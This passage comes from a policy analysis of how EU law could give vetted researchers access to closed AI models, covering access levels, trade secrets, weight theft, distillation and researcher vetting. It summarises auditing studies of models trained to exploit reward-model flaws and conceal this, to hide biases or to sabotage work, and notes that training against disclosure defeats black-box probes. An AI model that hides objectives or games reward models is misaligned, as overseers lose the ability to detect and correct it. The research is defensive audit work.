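The amount of fine-tuning a study needs varies enormously. Taylor and colleagues needed one training example, and Che and colleagues could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it, and assumed a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The fine-tuned model was still less capable overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. A clause should limit how much computing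 a provider has to supply free of charge, because large projects could otherwise exhaust what is available to everyone else.

### Full weights

Researchers who hold the weights can run all these experiments. They can also invent methods that no interface supports, compare two versions of a model weight by weight, and repeat a study years later. Che and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and Cywiński and colleagues all worked on models whose weights anyone can download.

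Few vetted researchers would need their own copy of the weights. The assumed 1 TB file fits on a portable drive, but running the model would take at least thirteen chips with 80 GB of memory each just to hold the weights, so a university without that hardware would gain nothing from the file. Researchers who can run arbitrary programs on the weights inside a controlled environment get nearly all the scientific benefit, and the provider doesn't have to hand over a copy of its most valuable asset that it could never take back.

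### Training data and internal documents

Researchers can search training data to trace where a behaviour came from, or to check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosure, from a list of excluded sources and sensitive topics, through the share of such material in the data, to the provider's selection methods and controlled searches of the data themselves. The more a provider discloses, the more competitors learn about how it builds its models.

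The best evidence for the value of training data comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Companies often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a model's answers during training. The experimenters gave their model invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

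| Team | Access | Result | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but used the model only as a black box | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into features that people can interpret. Within 90 minutes, one researcher on Team 1 found a feature related to flaws in reward models, which led to the invented documents. Team 3 was not allowed to use these tools. It prefilled the model's answers with text resembling private notes and noticed repeated mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the training data for those terms when another clue led it to the documents.

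Team 3 succeeded with black-box access and training data, so this experiment does not prove that black-box access fails. Team 4 had neither the data nor the weights, and its members were outside researchers, while many of the competitors were Anthropic's own staff. The authors believe that queries alone could have solved the task in principle. They also admit that the data may have made the task unrealistically easy, because a small number of documents stated the crucial information outright. In a commercial model, the cause of a behaviour might be spread across millions of texts.

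Researchers could also use internal documents to check whether the company tested its model properly. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. With full test reports and transcripts, an outsider could check whether a low score reflected a real limit in the model or a poor test. Company staff would first have to spend time removing dangerous details.

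### Whether deeper access finds more

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) started the debate with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) more bluntly describes most outside testing as "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". Newer experiments support a more limited claim.

Black-box methods performed best in the largest comparison. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. They used a second model to write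 many varied prompts for prefilling, continuing plain text or writing the user's side of the conversation.

Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the strongest training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from one, while with two of the black-box tools it found the bias in 15.

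These results reflect the investigator as much as the access. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. A human expert with the same kind of tool needed only 90 minutes in the earlier game. The agent also had no training data to search. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

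Black-box testing worked very well in a study of models that had not been trained to conceal sabotage. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that did not. An automated system produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. The system's summary had identified only one saboteur, so the auditor had to read the worst transcripts himself. He also knew that he was looking for sabotage.

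Training a model to conceal its objective can make black-box techniques less effective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, to rebuild the model with the hidden objective. After they trained the new model against disclosure, two black-box techniques that had sometimes exposed the original model's objective almost never worked. An internal feature still became active when the model exploited the invented flaws. However, the researchers did not run a game with teams, so they don't know whether an investigator would have noticed or understood the feature.

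Nearly all these experiments use models with deliberately planted faults, which may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. The experiments also come from a small group of researchers. Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote *AuditBench*, both hidden-objective studies, and the papers on secrets, sandbagging and sabotage. Researchers unconnected to a provider would need the access discussed here to test these findings on leading commercial models.

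The evidence favours rules that give almost every approved project a generous set of black-box functions, and give training data to teams that want to explain a behaviour. Access to activations or fine-tuning needs a more specific justification, such as a suspicion that the model conceals something or a question about the limits of its abilities. Applicants should be able to justify this access with argument and earlier research, without first taking months to show that queries had failed.

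### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues group many of these permissions into three "access levels" for outside tests of dangerous abilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, versions from different stages of training, a version without refusal training, chains of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
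| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, filters' responses | Tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own scoring rule, direct access to filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Major advances, or release decisions that depend on the tests |

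The authors matched the levels to three standards in the Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They consider AL1 the minimum that the Code requires and AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They placed white-box access in AL3 because no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model as of January 2026. Four months later, Apollo Research argued that access to activations should already count as the state of the art for tests of deception. A law that referred only to "state-of-the-art access" would leave the provider and the authority to settle that dispute.

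Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information about current practice, that others may read the Code differently, and that the levels will need updating. For a research right, the bigger problem is that the levels bundle permissions together. A team tracing a political bias to its source may need detailed training data, which belong to AL3, but no gradients or fine-tuning. The levels also leave out users' conversations, which are of little use for testing dangerous abilities before release but essential for studying harm to minors. Charnock and colleagues recommend using their full list of permissions as a menu, and a clause should do the same.

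### The least access that answers each question

The table is a starting point for applying a necessity condition. A project may need more access if the model conceals the behaviour or the effect is very small.

| Research question | Least access likely to answer it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| How many voters received wrong information from a chatbot? | A random sample of conversation records | Queries do not show what voters asked |
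| Do conversations with a chatbot become more harmful over several months? | Conversation records linked by user | Single transcripts do not show change in one person |
| Does a model rank applicants differently by name? | Queries at volume to a fixed version, with token probabilities for small differences | Records seldom contain CVs that differ only in the name |
| Did a new version make a chatbot more flattering? | Queries to the old and new versions | In records, the users may have changed too |
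| How much protection do the safeguards provide? | Queries with refusal training and filters removed separately | A refusal does not show what the model could have answered |
| Does a model behave better because it recognises a test? | Permission to edit its reasoning or activations | Reading alone does not show what causes the behaviour |
| What is the most a model can do in a dangerous field? | Fine-tuning through an interface | Queries can miss abilities that a little training restores |
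| Where did a behaviour come from? | Queries and searchable training data | Answers alone leave too many possible explanations |
| Does a model have a concealed objective? | Queries with prefilling and searchable training data, then activations if these fail | A model trained to conceal its objective may deny it |
| Did the provider test its model properly? | Full internal test reports and transcripts | A summary can hide a weak test |
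| Does a new method of analysis work on a leading model? | Weights in a controlled environment | An interface offers only the methods its designers foresaw |

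## Giving access without losing secrets, security or privacy

Even when a project clearly needs activations, fine-tuning or conversation records, the company may have good reasons for refusing access. The DSA already has a procedure for handling such objections. It gives companies less room to refuse than the term "trade secret" suggests, but it does not cover every danger a model poses.

### What a provider can object to

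Article 40(5), which Hannes Snellman reproduces, gives a provider 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend a request, but does not let the provider refuse it. The provider may ask for an amendment only if it does not have access to the data, or if giving access "will lead to significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

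Under Article 40(6), the provider must also propose an alternative, either another means of access or other data, that is "appropriate and sufficient for the purpose of the request". The coordinator of establishment has 15 days to decide. On the second ground, the European Commission's delegated regulation requires the coordinator to consider whether the provider has substantiated the vulnerabilities, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the terms of access already reduce it. If the provider does not answer the coordinator's questions in time, the coordinator decides without the answers. A provider that loses can ask for mediation, which it pays for and which lasts at most 40 working days. The coordinator may decline to take part, and either side can go to court at any point.

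Suppose a team requests activations and the provider replies that the activations would reveal how it built the model. The provider would have to show how that could happen under the terms in the request, which will be difficult if the activations stay on its own servers and only the team's results leave.

The trade-secret ground would therefore probably not defeat most requests for internals. Weights are valuable to whoever has a copy, but researchers can use them, study activations and fine-tune the model without getting one. The ground is stronger against requests for the composition of the training data, the methods for selecting that data, and internal test reports. This information is valuable because competitors do not know it, and researchers who read it in a secure room could remember it even if they could not copy it.

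Providers could exploit the option of offering "other data", for example by supplying the model's answers in place of its activations and claiming that the answers are sufficient. A coordinator used to platform records might not realise that they aren't. The coordinator can consult independent experts, but has only 15 days to decide. Under a clause for AI models, an alternative should count as sufficient only if it lets the research team carry out the analysis the coordinator approved.

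### Theft of the weights

A company cannot revoke stolen model weights, and whoever has them can run the model indefinitely and train away its safeguards. Each research team also adds people and computers that a thief could attack, and a university department is usually an easier target than an AI company. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) ranks threats to remote testing by the resources an attacker needs, from an access key posted online by accident to state espionage through unknown software flaws. The most sophisticated attackers could use side channels, such as a machine's power consumption, to infer what it is computing.

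Some risk remains even when the weights stay on the provider's servers. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model and might even allow someone to recover weights.

The best reply is to limit how much data can leave the system, as Bau (2024) proposes in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, because honest researchers need only small downloads and a thief needs an enormous one. If each project may download 100 megabytes a day, a thief with access to one project would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to take the whole 1 TB model from the earlier example. Someone who controlled the accounts of 50 projects would need only 200 days, so the provider should also cap the total for all projects and watch for unusual patterns.

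A download limit does not stop an intruder who breaks into the server by another route. The research system should therefore have the same protection as the company's other copies of the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can also distil a company's model without seeing its weights.

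In 2026, US companies and agencies alleged distillation attacks on US models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April, the White House also accused China, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named the three companies Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and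 Z.AI. The accusers are the Chinese companies' competitors and the US government, but providers are clearly worried about more than a theoretical risk.

Research access could be more useful for distillation than an ordinary account. It might be free and come with high usage limits, token probabilities and the model's full reasoning. The US agencies list extracting reasoning among the more advanced tactics. A provider also cannot identify distillation by volume alone. The hiring study described earlier might need 66,000 answers to compare two names, which is not far from the 100,000 queries in the attack on Gemini.

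But the accused companies did not need research access. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, they used the providers' own APIs, cloud services, resellers, proxies and subscriptions bought in bulk. These routes would remain open even if the EU gave researchers no access. A vetted researcher is also easier to catch than an anonymous customer, because the coordinator knows who they are and what they said they would do. A reviewer could distinguish thousands of nearly identical CVs, which would teach a rival model very little, from a wide range of programming problems with full reasoning, which would teach it a lot.

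The clause should prohibit researchers from using answers to train a general-purpose model, unless the coordinator has approved this as part of the project. It should not ban all training, because many studies need to train probes and small classifiers. If an application from outside the EU raises security concerns, the delegated regulation already allows the coordinator extra time to examine them.

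Companies' defences against distillation could also ruin honest research. The US agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A research team starting a large experiment looks much the same. If the provider altered its answers, the team could unknowingly publish false results. The clause should forbid providers from altering answers to vetted researchers. A provider that suspects abuse can suspend the account openly and tell the coordinator.

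### Dangerous abilities without safeguards

When a provider switches off a model's safeguards for a study, the people most at risk may have no connection to the provider or the researchers. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a version without refusal training to get help with a cyberattack. Honest researchers can also cause harm, because testing the safeguards may require them to collect prompts that get past the filters or build training examples that remove refusals. If these leak, attackers can use them on the public version.

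Article 40(5) does not mention danger to the public. A provider could describe a way past its filters as a vulnerability in its service, but neither of the article's two grounds easily covers a fine-tuned model that explains how to make a pathogen. A clause for AI models should add a third ground for serious risks to public safety. The provider should still have to propose an alternative, or it could use this ground to block most safety research.

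Narrower access would often be a good alternative. A team that studies protection against cyberattacks needs a model that will answer questions about hacking, but the filters for biology can stay on. Dangerous answers can stay inside the secure environment, where an expert or another model grades them, and the team can take out only the grades. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and records of everything a user does.

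These measures do not stop someone from remembering a dangerous answer. For work on biological or chemical weapons, the clause could require on-site access and background checks, though few university teams could then take part.

### Conversations and memorised text

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Removing names often doesn't protect them, because a diagnosis, a job and a small town may be enough to identify someone. Research on long-term harm requires linking a user's conversations over several months, which makes identification easier. The users never agreed to take part in the research. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* also points out that researchers could process the data in countries with weaker protection.

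However, EU data protection law does not always require consent. According to the delegated regulation, Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation that allows the provider to share the personal data that researchers request. Researchers need their own legal basis, such as a task in the public interest, and a further one for sensitive data such as health information. The coordinator checks this and can consult the data protection authorities. If the data leave the EU, an appropriate transfer mechanism is also required. These DSA provisions would not apply to an access right in the AI Act, so that right would have to create the provider's legal obligation itself.

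The operator of a secure environment can also control which results researchers can take out. It can block statistics about very small groups, or use differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution. For a count of users, a common method adds noise with an average size of 1/*ε*, where a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. If *ε* is 0.1, the count will be off by about 10 on average. That hardly matters if 4,000 voters received a wrong polling date, but it makes a count of 12 users with a rare delusion useless. The protection also weakens with every question about the same people, so the operator has to limit the number of questions. Researchers who need to read conversations closely, as Moore and colleagues did for their study of delusions, would have to read them inside the environment and get approval for any quotation.

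Models can also memorise personal details from their training text. Any customer may come across some of them, but researchers with deeper access could extract more. Tlaie and Farrell list attempts to reconstruct training data among the tests that outside evaluators should run, because they show whether a model leaks that data. The clause should therefore allow these attempts and let the team report how many people's details it found without taking the details with it.

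### Ways of giving access

The delegated regulation offers three broad options. The provider can send the data to the researchers through an interface, keep the data inside a secure processing environment run by itself or a third party, or set up some other arrangement. Providers publish their suggestions, but the coordinator decides which option to use.

If the coordinator chooses a secure processing environment, its operator must document that the environment minimises the risk of unauthorised copying, gives each researcher an individual identity, keeps identifiable access logs and provides enough computing power. The coordinator can also consider encryption, incident plans, the researchers' training and any confidentiality agreement.

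The most cautious way to give access to an AI model is in a room on the provider's premises, where researchers use the company's computers, without their own devices or a wireless connection, and leave with results that somebody has checked. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site testing to remote testing but consider it unfeasible for now, because states may see foreign inspectors as a threat and no international body could send them. These problems are smaller for researchers who visit a provider's European office, although the computers they connect to may still be in the United States. Travel would also be expensive for a small team whose study takes months.

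Remote access is cheaper and easier to repeat. The researchers send a program to the machines that run the model, and an operator checks the results before releasing them. In either case, some of the provider's staff will probably learn what the researchers are looking for. Those staff should be what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a "clean team" of people who may see confidential information but have no part in competitive decisions.

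Privacy-enhancing technologies can replace some of the trust these arrangements require. Most of the assessments in the table come from Tlaie and Farrell (March 2025).

| Technology | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Runs a program in a protected part of a machine that even the machine's operator cannot look into | Nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of weights |
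| Homomorphic encryption | Computes on encrypted data without decrypting them | Far from ready for modern language models |
| Secure multi-party computation | Lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its data secret | The parties must all take part in the calculation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves a statement about a model without revealing the model | Untested on the most advanced models |
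| Differential privacy | Adds noise to results | Hides rare cases |

### Two trials with a company veto

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for private data analysis, has tried some of these technologies with companies. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two of the trials.

The first, in 2023, involved the French video platform Dailymotion. The company put data on its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data to use while developing a program. They then sent the program with an explanation of what they wanted to find out. Dailymotion reviewed it and let it run on the real data. Without seeing the underlying records, the researchers learned that the platform did not disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos.

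In the second trial, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used a secure enclave to keep secrets from each other. The institute supplied biology questions, Anthropic supplied a model, and the enclave produced certificates that it had run only the program both sides had approved. Anthropic could see that program but not the questions. Hiding the questions would help research on weapons, where the questions themselves may be dangerous, and would stop a company from training its model on the test.

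The evaluation took less than two hours, but neither the questions nor the model was actually secret. The questions came from a public dataset, and the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and anyone can download. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights, so a model with a trillion is more than 600 times as large. Beers and Toner acknowledge that the largest models will require significant engineering work, but they consider the basic research problems solved.

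In all of OpenMined's deployments up to then, the company could approve or reject every research question. Under Article 40(4), the coordinator makes that decision. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop for important research that companies reject. A clause could let the provider check whether a program does what the coordinator approved and whether it endangers security, but not judge whether the question is worth asking.

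Secure systems can also hinder research even when nobody refuses access. OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* warns that a secure environment is no use if it holds the wrong data, lacks documentation or restricts the tools researchers need. OpenMined has an interest in recommending the kind of system it builds, but the warning applies to its own systems too.

### Remote research on open models

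The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States already lets researchers study and change the internals of large models on computers they do not control. Northeastern University developed it, and the supercomputing centre NCSA at the University of Illinois provides the machines. The models include Llama 3.1 405B and a small version of gpt-oss (NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*). Access is free, but users need a US affiliation or collaborator (NDIF's *The Fabric*).

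*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how NDIF works. A researcher uses NDIF's open-source software, NNsight, to write a program stating which values to read or change while the model runs. NNsight converts the program into a graph, which serves as a plan of the experiment, and sends it to NDIF. The server carries out the plan between the model's own calculations and returns only the values the researcher marked to save. Many researchers can share one loaded copy of the model because no one's changes to it are permanent. In the paper's tests, running an experiment remotely was faster than loading the model onto one's own machine when the model had about 3 billion weights or more.

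NDIF is good evidence that research on internals does not require researchers to have their own copy of the weights. It is much weaker evidence that a closed model would be safe on such a system, because all of NDIF's models are open and nobody has a reason to steal them. NDIF has users work on a copy of the weights so that they cannot damage the original. For a closed model, the system would also have to stop users from saving that copy. The researchers who run NDIF want other people to use it, whereas a company forced to provide access might make its system slow or badly documented.

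Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could technically support the same approach while keeping their weights secret. They mention that Anthropic's staff use an internal system, Garçon, to inspect and modify large models remotely. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to argue that remote research on internals is technically impossible. But Garçon runs any code its users write, which is acceptable for employees but too risky for outsiders. NNsight works only with models built in PyTorch, a common programming library, so a company that uses something else would need to adapt it.

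### A study of activations, step by step

Suppose a team wants to know whether a commercial model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The team has 20,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, half of each kind. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a single layer would produce 320 GB of activations for these prompts, and all 100 layers would produce 32 TB. The team needs to analyse these activations but does not need to take them away.

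1. The team develops its program on an open model.
2. It sends the program and the prompts to the operator of the secure environment. The operator checks that the program uses only the model version and layers in the coordinator's request, and that it does not save weights or connect to the internet.
3. The program runs the model, reads the activations and trains a probe on 15,000 of the prompts. It then tests the probe on the other 5,000.
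4. The program saves 5,000 scores, the probe's accuracy and the probe itself.
5. The operator checks these files and releases them.

The operator logs who signed in, which program and model version they used, how many tokens they processed, what left the environment and who approved it. Researchers' prompts are more sensitive because the provider could train its next model on them. An independent operator could store the prompts and show them to the provider only if there was evidence of misuse.

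Before releasing the results, the operator compares them with what the team said it would take out. At four bytes each, 5,000 scores come to 20 kilobytes, so a file of several gigabytes would be an obvious warning sign. The operator also checks any examples the team wants to publish for personal data and dangerous text.

Some information can still leak. The probe contains one number for each value in the layer, so its length reveals that the layer has 16,000 values, a detail companies often keep secret. The team could leave the probe in the environment, but other researchers would then have to apply for access to examine it. A dishonest researcher could also hide other information in the scores. The 20 kilobytes would hold only one fifty-millionth of the weights, but they would easily hold a secret system prompt. Requiring rounded scores would reduce this risk. A researcher who later works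 with another AI company will also still remember what they learned about this one.

### Who pays for the computing

The delegated regulation does not say who pays for the computing power in a secure environment. This may not matter much for platform data, but running a model is more expensive. The 1 TB model needs at least thirteen chips, and since servers commonly hold eight, the operator would probably use sixteen. At an assumed price of €3 per chip per hour, running them all year would cost about €420,000. If 40 projects could share the model, as they can on NDIF, each would cost about €10,500. If each project needed its own copy for the whole year, as on a system like Garçon, the total would be nearly €17 million.

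Charnock and colleagues note that companies may also lack staff with both the experience and the time to set up safeguards. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards, so that the two sides do not have to negotiate every detail.

US taxpayers fund much of NDIF. The National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern $9 million for it, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. The EU could fund a similar service for closed models, run by a neutral host of the kind Bau proposes. This would prevent the provider from watching or obstructing the researchers, but the provider would have to entrust its weights to another organisation, giving thieves one more place to steal them from. For the most valuable models, it would be safer to leave the weights with the provider and have an independent body operate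 the access system.

The provider should pay for building that system and for a fixed amount of computing per project, because otherwise it could keep researchers out by charging high prices. Researchers whose projects need more, such as large fine-tuning experiments, should pay the actual cost from their grants.

### Limits on publication

Article 40(8) requires vetted researchers to publish their results, subject to users' rights under data protection law, but it does not mention trade secrets. They can still restrict publication, because the coordinator may take confidentiality agreements into account when setting the terms of access. A broad agreement could let a company suppress an embarrassing result by calling it confidential.

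A fixed review period would be better. The provider could see the paper before publication and identify specific passages that reveal a trade secret, personal data or an unfixed vulnerability. The Code of Practice's normal limit of 30 business days is a reasonable model, and the researchers could publish if the provider did not respond in time. If they disagreed with an objection, the coordinator or another independent body would decide. When a result is too dangerous to publish in full, such as a reliable way to get weapon instructions from a model, the researchers could publish the finding without the method and give the complete version to the AI Office.

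Publishing details of a study before it starts can also undermine it. The delegated regulation requires the coordinator to publish an overview of each request, including the research topic and the data requested. A platform can hardly change last year's records after reading the overview, but an AI company could retrain its model before the experiment begins. The coordinator should therefore be able to delay publication, and the provider should have to preserve the model version named in the request from the day the request arrives.

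Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality rules should not weaken whistleblower protections. Any agreement with a provider should state that researchers may alert the authorities to a serious danger without waiting for the review period to end.

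## Choosing who vets researchers and enforces their access

Someone has to apply the safeguards for secrets, security and privacy. For most of the large platforms, Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, does this. Researchers have been able to apply for vetted access since October 2025, and there is now some evidence of how well this works, most of it discouraging.

### The first year of vetted access

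The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, expected many applications. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) covered 116 researchers between March and May 2025. Of these, 103 planned to file a total of 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them within six months. The survey spread through researchers' own networks, so it probably reached the most interested researchers, and the regulator calls the figures indicative.

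Coordinators across the EU received 49 applications in the nearly seven months to 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about a ninth of what the survey's respondents alone had planned for the first six months. Some of the 49 concern AI features.

Approvals were slow even though there were few applications. According to a summary in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search*, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants, said in a talk on 16 September that coordinators were going through several rounds of questions with applicants and had not yet approved anyone. If that is right, AlgorithmWatch was presumably still waiting for the data for its study of Google's AI Overviews.

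Seiling and colleagues warned that Coimisiún na Meán could become a "single point of failure", because no other authority can order most of the large platforms to open their data. The warning still holds, but there are too few applications for a backlog to be the main problem. Each application is hard to assess because, according to a legal note published by Mondaq, the regulator has to weigh the company's security concerns, judge whether the research contributes to understanding systemic risk, apply data protection and copyright law, and monitor the researchers after access begins. These tasks would be at least as hard for requests to access AI models.

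One rejected team has described its experience in detail. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 election. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025 through the Dutch coordinator. The Irish refusal came on 19 February, about sixteen weeks later. They had failed five of the seven conditions in Article 40(8):

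- They had not proved that they worked for a research organisation, because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts (it reads only English and Irish).
- They had said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential.
- They had not justified the data and the time frames they asked for.
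- They had not explained well enough what they would publish and how they would protect personal data.

These applicants were careful. Two had taken part in a pilot on Article 40 hosted by the European Research Council, and they had followed standards that had won them research grants. They now advise colleagues to treat the application as a legal procedure in which the university, with its lawyers and security officers, is the real applicant.

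An AI research group with an excellent experiment could fail on the same paperwork. A clause for AI models should let a university prove its status and general security arrangements once, for all its projects. It should also let researchers name several providers in one application. The DSA requires a separate application for each service, which is partly why 103 people planned 602 of them. AI researchers routinely compare models from different companies, and under that rule a team testing five companies' models for bias in hiring would need five separate approvals.

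Funding is another obstacle. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) write in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that researchers often need data to win a grant, but also need a grant to get through the application for data. In the Irish survey, 58 percent named the need for secure funding as a barrier, more than named the application process (47 percent) or compliance (45 percent). Experiments on models also need computing time, so researchers would depend even more on grants. The vetting body could solve this problem by approving a project provisionally, perhaps for a year, on condition that it secures funding.

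Pierri and colleagues also list conflicting interests, the companies' far larger legal teams, and differences in language, because researchers think about method while officials think about liability. They report that some platforms alluded to legal action against researchers during meetings, and 43 percent of survey respondents worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions. A clause should therefore turn the Code of Practice's promise not to pursue evaluators into a legal protection.

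### What happened when X did the vetting

Under paragraph 12, which covers public data, the company decides which researchers qualify. The Commission's fine on X in December 2025 shows how badly this can work. Of the €120 million total, €40 million was for obstructing researchers (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). For five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 percent of applications. It told the Commission about only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but gave them two weeks to answer its questions.

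X was an extreme case but not the only one. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) draws on 180 survey responses about platforms' access programmes and interviews with 19 researchers. Most applicants had heard nothing or been rejected, and interviewees complained of refusals without a sufficient reason. In the Irish survey, two of the 27 people who had used a platform's access programme had received everything they requested.

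AI companies that sign the Code of Practice are in much the same position as X was. They choose among applicants after a model's release and have no deadline for answering them. A binding right should remove that choice, even for ordinary queries.

The fine also came late. The Commission published its preliminary findings in July 2024 and reached a decision 17 months later, roughly two years after the duty began. In that time an AI company would have replaced its main model more than once. A clause should provide for daily penalties from the first missed deadline and quick interim orders, such as an order to keep a model version running during the dispute.

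Researchers also need a way to start a dispute. Under the delegated regulation, only the platform can request mediation. Participants in a 2025 workshop objected to this imbalance while the rules were still a draft (Albert and Leerssen, *Workshop Report*). They worried about unusable data as well as refused requests. For a model, the equivalent of unusable data could be an interface that times out or returns activations from the wrong layer. Researchers should be able to complain to the vetting body and get a decision within a few weeks.

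Nobody has yet tested enforcement of paragraph 4. The fine concerned only public data, and if coordinators had approved no researchers by mid-September, no platform had by then been ordered to give access under that paragraph.

### Asking for what outsiders do not know exists

Goanta and colleagues call the central difficulty of Article 40 a "standoff". Platforms demand that researchers specify the data they want, but only the platforms know what data they collect, infer and keep. To find out what data researchers could request from TikTok, Goanta and colleagues had to piece together the company's documentation, data that users had donated and what its research interface returns. Goanta and Iamnitchi's application, for example, was refused because it did not sufficiently justify the data requested.

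Researchers have suggested several ways to find out what data a platform holds. Participants in the workshop suggested starting with an exploratory request and refining later ones, and asking former employees what the platform is likely to have. Seiling and colleagues recommend checking the official data catalogues against other documentation and employees' presentations. The catalogues were still "highly superficial" in September 2026, according to Bruns's account of Weller's talk. The preamble to the delegated regulation, on EUR-Lex, partly encourages this by letting platforms base a catalogue on documents they wrote for other audiences, such as advertisers and app developers.

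Outsiders can easily name the main parts of an AI model, but they don't know which versions a company has kept, which filters surround them, which tests staff have run, how long logs are kept, or what the company's internal research tools can do. Suppose a team notices that a chatbot's answers about elections got worse in March. It requests the February and March versions of the model and finds them identical. The company had started sending simple questions to a smaller, cheaper model, which the team didn't request because it didn't know the model existed.

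A published inventory would have prevented this mistake. It should list:

- each model version that the company has used in a product or for its staff's everyday work, with dates
- the filters and the rules that send a question to one model or another
- the types of logs, the fields they contain and how long the company keeps them
- the titles and dates of internal tests
- the categories of training data
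- the operations that the company's own research tools allow, such as reading particular layers, computing gradients or fine-tuning

The last item matters most, because a list of stored data would leave out activations. The definitions also need care. CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, proposed in 2023 that platforms publish code books and explain, for example, whether a count of "posts" includes deleted ones. An AI company would have to explain whether a "conversation" ends when the user closes the window, and whether two models with the same name but different system prompts count as one version.

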